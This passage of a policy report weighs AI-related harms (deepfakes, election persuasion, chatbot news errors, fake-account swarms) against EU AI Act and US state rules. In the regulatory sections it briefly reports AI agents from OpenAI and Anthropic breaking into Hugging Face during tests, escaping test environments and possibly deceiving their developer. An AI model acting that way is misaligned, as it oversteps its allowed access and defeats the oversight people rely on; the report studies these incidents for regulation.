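Grok is harder to classify, but its case fits the looser test in recital 111 better than article 3(65). Although Grok came from one of the leading AI companies, other companies' image models were at least as capable and did not flood a social network. Grok did because X offered the tool to a huge audience with weak safeguards and published the results automatically.

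Capability matters more for video. The IWF found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, a period in which video models improved greatly and good open-weight ones became available. For a short time, the most realistic videos may require a model close to the best available. Safeguards on the newest video models can delay this use, but probably only until an open-weight model of similar quality appears.

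## False content and political persuasion

A fake video of a politician is usually legal, but it could do serious harm if it changed the result of an election. For that to happen, someone has to make and distribute the video, and voters have to see it, believe it and act differently because of it.

Researchers can collect and count fakes, but it is much harder to find out who saw them, and secret ballots make it harder still to find out whether they changed anyone's vote. Experiments provide good evidence that AI can change opinions, but researchers paid nearly all the participants.

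### Fakes in the elections of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A magician made the recording and said it took him less than 20 minutes. A regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Biden won the primary, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

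Counts of such fakes were low that year, though many people had expected many more. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's general election campaign and 11 during the European and French campaigns. Meta said AI material made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around the year's main elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes. About half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the rest cheaply without AI.

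The counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised and messages in private chats. The Turing Institute also found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. This does not rule out an effect because, as the institute explained, there was too little data on how such material affects voters.

The most serious case of 2024 was in Romania, where the main issue was how content was spread. In December, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for a little-known candidate. Their documents dealt more with networks of accounts and paid influencers than with AI-made fakes.

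In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She won with 63% of the vote, so any votes the fake may have cost her did not change the result.

### The US midterms of 2026

AI was far more common in the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than in the 2024 election cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-made adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher, because AI is hard to detect. Still, $137 million is a little over 1% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the research firm AdImpact had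 forecast for all political adverts in the 2026 cycle.

Not all AI-made adverts are false, and some are hard to classify. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes one in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seems to read out his old social media posts. He had written the words but never filmed the video. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released the advert with an "AI generated" label in small print. In another, from a Republican candidate in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff seems to say that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. No federal rule restricted either advert. The first misleads viewers mainly about how Talarico said something, while the second fabricates a damaging remark by Ossoff.

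False images also spread after real events. After immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis, an AI-made picture showed one of the victims, Alex Pretti, on his knees with a pistol to his head. Mainstream news media and at least one member of Congress circulated it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. The article argues that fakes don't have to persuade a majority, because they could frighten some people out of voting. This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence that it has happened.

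Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI fakes changed any of the midterm results. It would be hard to separate one advert's effect from the effect of everything else voters saw.

### Why more fakes may not deceive more people

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They considered three reasons for thinking that generative AI will make misinformation worse, and rejected each of them:

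- AI will increase the quantity of false content. But there is already more than anyone can read, and most people see little of it. Those who consume a lot are a small group who go looking for it, so their demand sets the limit.
- AI will make false content more convincing. But its producers could already have made it look more professional, and mostly didn't bother because their audience believes it anyway. Reliable sources can use the same tools.
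- AI will tailor false content to each person. But a tailored message still has to reach that person, and it may not be much more persuasive than an ordinary one.

Good evidence supports the first reply. Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. Grinberg and colleagues studied Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

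Later experiments support the third. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The argument about demand is weaker just after a shocking event. In the first hours after the Minneapolis shootings, many people wanted pictures, and reliable ones were scarce. A convincing fake can then reach people who would never visit a website known for false stories.

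Simon and colleagues also wrote about content such as articles, pictures and videos. Since then, most of the evidence that AI can change people's minds has come from studies of conversations with AI, which work differently.

### How far a conversation can move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments so far, which *Science* published in December 2025. They asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, had them talk to one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, then asked again. Across all the conditions, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that it had written. (Argyle and colleagues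 found no clear advantage for interaction, but in much smaller studies.)

Models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. Instructing them to focus on facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them personal data about the listener never added more than one point. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts.

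Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts will "run out of good ones".

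The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A more honest model may therefore be just as persuasive, though its developer would have to prioritize accuracy.

The experiments also suggest that persuasion doesn't depend entirely on the most capable models. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that probably took about the same amount differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the main training run. When the researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive of several possible replies from a small open-weight model, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget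 could do the same without a company's safeguards.

Changing people's minds about a well-known candidate is harder than changing their minds about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They compare this with realistic estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though the two scales are different.

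*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the largest shift in the American experiment was 3.9 points, among likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot. The Star's *Studies* (2025) gives the same result. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, but it seems to have swapped the two groups.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, and opposition supporters moved by about 10 points. One in ten participants there reported changing how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Some might have changed their minds anyway. Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature's press release, but a real campaign might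 hide this.

In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts, so that instruction evidently isn't enough to prevent inaccurate claims.

### Contests with debaters and fundraisers

A chatbot that is more persuasive than an advert might still be no better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 under a slightly different title. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they had people and AI models argue for the same British policies in text chats, without telling the listeners which they were talking to.

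The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Another group had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
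| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among listeners who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. Coaching made little difference. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours studying their own past chats and what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

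The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This suggests that the AI's arguments were no better than the debaters', but that it could fit in many more of them. If so, the result may not apply to spoken debate, where an AI can't talk six times as fast as a person. Listeners also seem to have little protection against false claims, since whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how often it got facts wrong.

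Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give up money, since changing an opinion in a survey costs them nothing. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a chat, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about another topic, talking to one of 18 professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

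The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, but they were presumably more used to talking than typing. Giving away part of a pound is also a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

### How long the effects last

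Most of the change in opinion wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants in their persuasion contests again. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
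| British policies, GPT-4o | One month | 36 to 42% |
| US presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| Immigration policy | Five weeks | 57% |
| British policies, 2026 contests | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

A campaign could avoid this by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote or by repeating them, though no one has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Two points can still decide a close election, but only if a large share of voters have had the conversation.

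### Getting people to listen

Most of these experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot. The immigration result in the table comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). They also tried to recruit people as a campaign would, with an advert on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote two or more messages.

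At that rate, if a campaign showed such an advert to a million people, about 8,800 would talk to the bot. If each of them moved by 12.9 points, as in the 2026 results, the average shift across the million would be 0.11 points. Months later, it would be less than 0.02. These rough estimates are probably too high, because the conversations in the experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes and someone who clicks on an advert may leave after two.

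Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video adverts. The comparison assumes that only 1% of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life, while a chatbot would keep its full effect. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. With the median answer of 14%, adverts would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

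Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. In the same study, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that said it was human.

Finding an audience is much less of a problem for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. According to The Standard, a survey by a foundation for American political consultants found that one in five voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. A developer that trained its chatbot to favour one side slightly could reach voters without buying adverts. There is no good evidence that any developer has done this on purpose, but Hackenburg and colleagues see it as one way persuasive AI could concentrate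 power.

### Errors in chatbots' answers about the news

A chatbot can also accidentally misinform people who ask it about the news. In the largest audit, published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, found in 31% of answers, which included missing or misleading references and claims that the cited source did not support. A fifth of the answers had major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information.

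The broadcasters' findings call for some caution because the broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience and graded the answers themselves. But sourcing is fairly easy to check, and the Tow Center at Columbia University also found weak sourcing in an earlier test. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked which article each came from. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong.

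NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. In August 2025 ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the increase came from the chatbots answering every question in 2025, after declining to answer 31% of them in 2024. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard words some of its questions as a propagandist would, so ordinary users probably get fewer false answers.

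All three audits are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced most of the models. Newer models may well be more accurate, but the sourcing problem comes partly from the web pages a chatbot finds, and a better model doesn't necessarily find better ones.

Propagandists can exploit this by publishing pages for chatbots to read. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point to the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits. They think the network is meant for the programs that collect text for AI models.

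How well this works is disputed. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues, using their own questions, found false claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable media had barely covered. This suggests that the chatbots used the false claims because they found little else, and that more coverage of those subjects by reliable media would help.

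### Swarms of fake people

Schroeder and colleagues' main concern, in a 2026 *Science* article, is a swarm of AI agents that pose as independent people. The agents they describe keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared goal in different styles, and adjust to how people respond. One person could run thousands of them.

The argument that false content is limited by demand only partly applies to swarms of fake accounts. One more false article adds little to the thousands that already exist, but people also judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can change that impression without a single false statement. Suppose that 12 of the 20 people who comment in a local forum oppose a new road and the other 8 support it. Ten fake supporters would turn a 60% majority against the road into a 60% majority for it. Someone who reads the forum to learn what the neighbours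 think would be misled, even if every argument in it were true.

Past campaigns of this kind achieved little. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this partly reflects the limits of running operations by hand, which AI could remove. A sceptic could answer that the Russian accounts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and that more accounts would reach the same people. A swarm might avoid this by joining ordinary communities and staying there for months.

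One experiment suggests that AI accounts can persuade people online without being noticed. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, and some invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. Users often said the comments had changed their view. The forum's members were furious when they found out, and the researchers decided not to publish the results formally, so nobody has properly reviewed them. The experiment also did not test whether AI accounts can imitate a crowd, because they wrote separate comments.

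Hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves in the Hugging Face attack, so the ability of AI agents to coordinate is no longer in doubt. But there is no public evidence that a swarm of agents has changed what a population believes. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped more than 20 operations that year that tried to misuse its models, including covert political campaigns, and that none of the campaigns had built a lasting audience. A careful operator would use open-weight models instead, and OpenAI can't see those campaigns.

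Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions conditional. They expect the harm to depend on how social media companies rank posts and remove fake accounts, and they acknowledge that people may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news organisations.

### Doubt about true material

Fakes could also do harm by making people doubt things that are real. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was made with AI. This was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. It would not have been easy if there had been only one camera.

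Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain from such denials, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. When people read about a scandal, a politician who called the story false kept more support than one who didn't respond, but the denial didn't help when people saw the scandal on video. The researchers did most of this work before realistic AI video was common, so people may now be more willing to believe such a denial.

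The effect on general trust is less certain. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 people in Britain, Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama deceived few viewers but left many unsure whether it was real. Those who were unsure then trusted news on social media less, which might be sensible if it applied only to unreliable posts.

General suspicion can do more harm than the fakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees 95 true political claims and five false ones, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. After many warnings about deepfakes, they believe 75% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. They now believe one fewer false claim, but also about five fewer true ones.

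Schroeder and colleagues add that some propagandists may want people to discover their fakes, because that also spreads confusion. The same confusion could arise without a propagandist. An agent did kill Alex Pretti, but anyone who wants to deny it can now point to the well-known fake picture of him.

### Which part counts as harmful manipulation

Under the Code of Practice, false content is a specified risk only if it meets the test for harmful manipulation, a strategic distortion aimed at large populations or powerful people. Applied to the cases in this section, the test gives roughly these results:

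| Case | Probable place in the Code |
|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a source in an answer about the news | False content |
| Someone posts a fake picture of a shooting to get attention | False content |
| A party invents a quotation for an opponent in a video advert | Arguably harmful manipulation, since it is deliberate and aimed at many voters |
| A swarm poses as thousands of citizens | Harmful manipulation |
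| A developer secretly trains its chatbot to favour a candidate | Harmful manipulation |
| A campaign's chatbot says whom it works for and argues with accurate facts | Probably neither |

The dividing line therefore depends more on intention and scale than on truth. A swarm that made only accurate statements would still deceive people about who was speaking. The persuasion experiments are harder to place, because the most persuasive models simply gave people a lot of information, some of it wrong, and it is unclear how many errors would turn persuasion into distortion.

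## What the rules require, and which of these harms they reach

The harms described so far fall under several different laws because different organizations control the safeguards against them. A model's developer can train it to refuse a request, a social network can take down a picture, and a water company can disconnect a pump from the internet. In the EU, the AI Act applies to developers, the Digital Services Act to online platforms, and other laws to utilities. Three American states have also passed laws on the most capable models, but these cover fewer harms.

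### What a provider has to do

The AI Act tells providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but gives few details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn these duties into a procedure:

1. Identify the risks. The provider lists what could go wrong, decides which risks are systemic, and adds the four specified ones.
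2. Write scenarios that describe how each risk could become real.
3. Test the model. Some tests must be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody expected.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with limits that the provider has set, leaving a safety margin.
5. If the risk is too high, add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, then repeat the assessment.
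6. Send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report by the time the model goes on the market.

The fourth step is the weak point because the provider both sets the limits and decides whether its own model is within them. The report makes this decision easier to check, since it must justify the decision and include at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. But a provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, so the model may already be on sale when officials read it.

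Providers must also protect a model against thieves as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. This duty doesn't apply if a better model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little. After release, providers must give independent evaluators free access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

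The Code also sets deadlines for a first report when a model has directly or indirectly led to serious harm. They run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough.

| Harm | First report due within | Earlier case of a similar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | None known |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The break-in at Hugging Face |
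| Death | 10 days | Bowen Wan's, if ChatGPT contributed to it |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The man who replaced table salt with bromide |

The two-day deadline may apply less often than it seems, because most disruptions are reversible. Ukrainian engineers restored most of the power within about six hours in 2015, and the Spanish blackout of 2025 lasted about ten hours. Under a literal reading, neither would have triggered the two-day deadline, even if an AI model had caused it. The provider would still have had to report a cyberattack within five days or a death within ten.

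A provider may also learn of an incident late, as OpenAI did with the break-in at Hugging Face. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer may never find out.

The reporting deadlines also cover some harms that providers don't have to assess in advance. A company that decides mental health is not a systemic risk of its model must still report a suicide if it reasonably suspects that its chatbot contributed. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final analysis of the causes within 60 days. These reports could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on chatbots and mental health, but they go to the authorities, not the public.

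### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Before the first companies signed, Meta had said it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

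Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Their absence matters because both release open-weight models, and in government tests the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 never stopped it from attempting an attack. The European Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Providers have longer to bring older models into compliance. The Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models, but only from August 2027 for models that were already available in August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, is one of the older models.

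### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which also reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. It has few people for this work. Before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 more staff. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the Commission.

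The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

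The Commission then turned to the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter reporting deadlines alone won't help much, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

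The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A breach could cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Commission has not yet found one.

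Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answers that the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

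The Commission's position has some support in article 55 of the Act, which, as KultureGeek notes, also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. The exemption is also a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale. But if the lawyers are right, the Act's toughest rules don't apply during the stage when the most serious known incidents with AI agents began.

### Thresholds in three American states

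California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

All three laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define by the size of the harm and by what the model did to cause it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also finds the three consistent.

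| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Or property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Causes covered | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | Virtually the same, according to law firms | Virtually the same, according to law firms |
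| Incident report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The harm must come from a single incident. If chatbots contributed to 500 suicides a year, the total would be ten times the threshold for deaths, but each death would be a separate incident, and none of the listed causes would fit. The same is true of most wrong medical advice and of the sexualised images Grok made.

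Read literally, the human oversight condition in California's definition excludes attacks in which a person supervises the model. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on the power grid, approved each step, and caused a blackout that killed 100 people, the definition would not cover it. The EU's Code would cover it, because its description of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for people. This is a large gap, because most of the experts quoted earlier expect AI to help human attackers before it replaces them.

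Loss of control counts as a reportable incident in Illinois only if it causes death or injury, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably not have qualified on that ground. It might still have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased the risk of a catastrophe.

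Illinois is stricter in other ways. Large developers must pass independent audits, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that they must also send the state a summary, about every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. Because this rule explicitly mentions internal use, the EU lawyers' argument about research would be much harder to make against it.

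### The laws on platforms and utilities

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, and before they introduce a function that could seriously change the risks, they must assess how their service affects:

- the spread of illegal content
- fundamental rights
- public debate, elections and public security
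- gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. These companies therefore have to assess harm to mental health and elections, which the AI Act's Code largely leaves to a developer's judgement. But the DSA was written with public posts and search results in mind, so it fits Grok's pictures on X much better than a private conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone's delusions.

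The DSA doesn't make false content illegal. A platform can reduce the harm by showing a fake to fewer people or adding a warning. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and deployers to label deepfakes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Labels may help people recognise a fake video, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI was just as persuasive.

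Utilities have their own rules. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health to manage their cyber risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. It covers accidents as well as attacks, so it applies to an outage caused by a rushed software patch. But it generally exempts small firms, which may include some of the water utilities least able to defend themselves. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems, then withdrew the order after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

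| Harm | Main EU rules | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | AI Act, as a compulsory subject; NIS2 for the victim | Attackers with their own copy of a model; small utilities |
| Biological weapon | AI Act, as a compulsory subject | Specialised design models |
| Outage without an attacker | NIS2 | Small firms |
| Wrong medical advice, harm to mental health | AI Act, if the provider judges the risk systemic; incident reports | No compulsory assessment in advance |
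| Sexual abuse images, other illegal content | DSA; criminal law; the AI Act's ban on certain image tools | Small foreign sites; private copies |
| False content | DSA; labelling rules; AI Act if it amounts to harmful manipulation | Private chats and groups |

People who suffer harm can also sue. Under a new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and compensation can cover medically recognised psychological damage. This could matter more to a family than a developer's risk assessment, but the family would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm. A court might presume that it did if the technical evidence is too complex.

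### Objections to the rules

Critics of the word "systemic" have a fair complaint, because finance, the DSA and the AI Act each use it differently. Grok's images, for example, can be a systemic risk under the DSA without clearly being one under the AI Act. This needn't cause trouble, since a law can define its own terms, but the AI Act's article and recital disagree about whether reach alone is enough to make a risk systemic. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* takes the view that it is. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot can't be sure which duties apply.

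Another objection is that a threshold based on computing power misses small models that do a lot of harm. An image model altered at home to make abuse pictures may fall far below the threshold. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, according to its developer, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Defenders of the threshold can answer that it only decides which models get attention first, because the Commission can designate others, including after an alert from its scientific panel, as noted in the letter. The Commission could designate an unusually capable chatbot trained with little compute, but probably not a model that can only design proteins, because its power covers only general-purpose models. The DNA screening described earlier is a better safeguard for protein-design models.

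Rules on models also can't secure a controller that a supermarket has left open to the internet. The attackers who ruined the food in French shops may not have used AI. The invented example in the first section roughly shows how the two kinds of rule compare. In it, AI helped attackers understand the equipment in industrial plants, which raised damaging attacks on the plants from 0.2 to 1.0 a year.

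| Invented case | Damaging attacks a year | After an unrestricted model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards deny AI's help to half the attackers | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Plants halve attackers' access | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Safeguards on models help until attackers can download an equally good model without them, which takes four to six months according to the British estimates. Better protection of the plants keeps working after that. The objection is right that model rules can't replace infrastructure rules, but the delay is still valuable if utilities use it to disconnect and repair their equipment.

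In a letter, some critics argue that the four compulsory risks are too narrow because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in general, including democracy. It also seems odd that the list omits harm to mental health and child sexual abuse material, which people already suffer from, but includes engineered epidemics, which AI has not yet caused.

It is reasonable to regulate rare catastrophes and common injuries differently. Regulators can't wait for an epidemic to find out whether a model helps to cause one, so tests before release are essential. They can learn about common harms from what happens to users, provided they get the data. But this doesn't justify leaving mental health to the provider's judgement. A company with hundreds of millions of users could have a duty to measure their mental health, even if it needn't set capability limits as it does for weapons.

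The opposite criticism is that the Code's wider list is too broad to apply. It includes freedom of expression, economic security and animal welfare, and a provider could write something about each without reducing any risk. A provider has to use some judgement, because a coding model and a companion chatbot endanger different people. Providers must describe to the AI Office how they chose their risks, so officials can ask why a company with a popular chatbot left out mental health. Outsiders have less chance to question these choices, because providers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.
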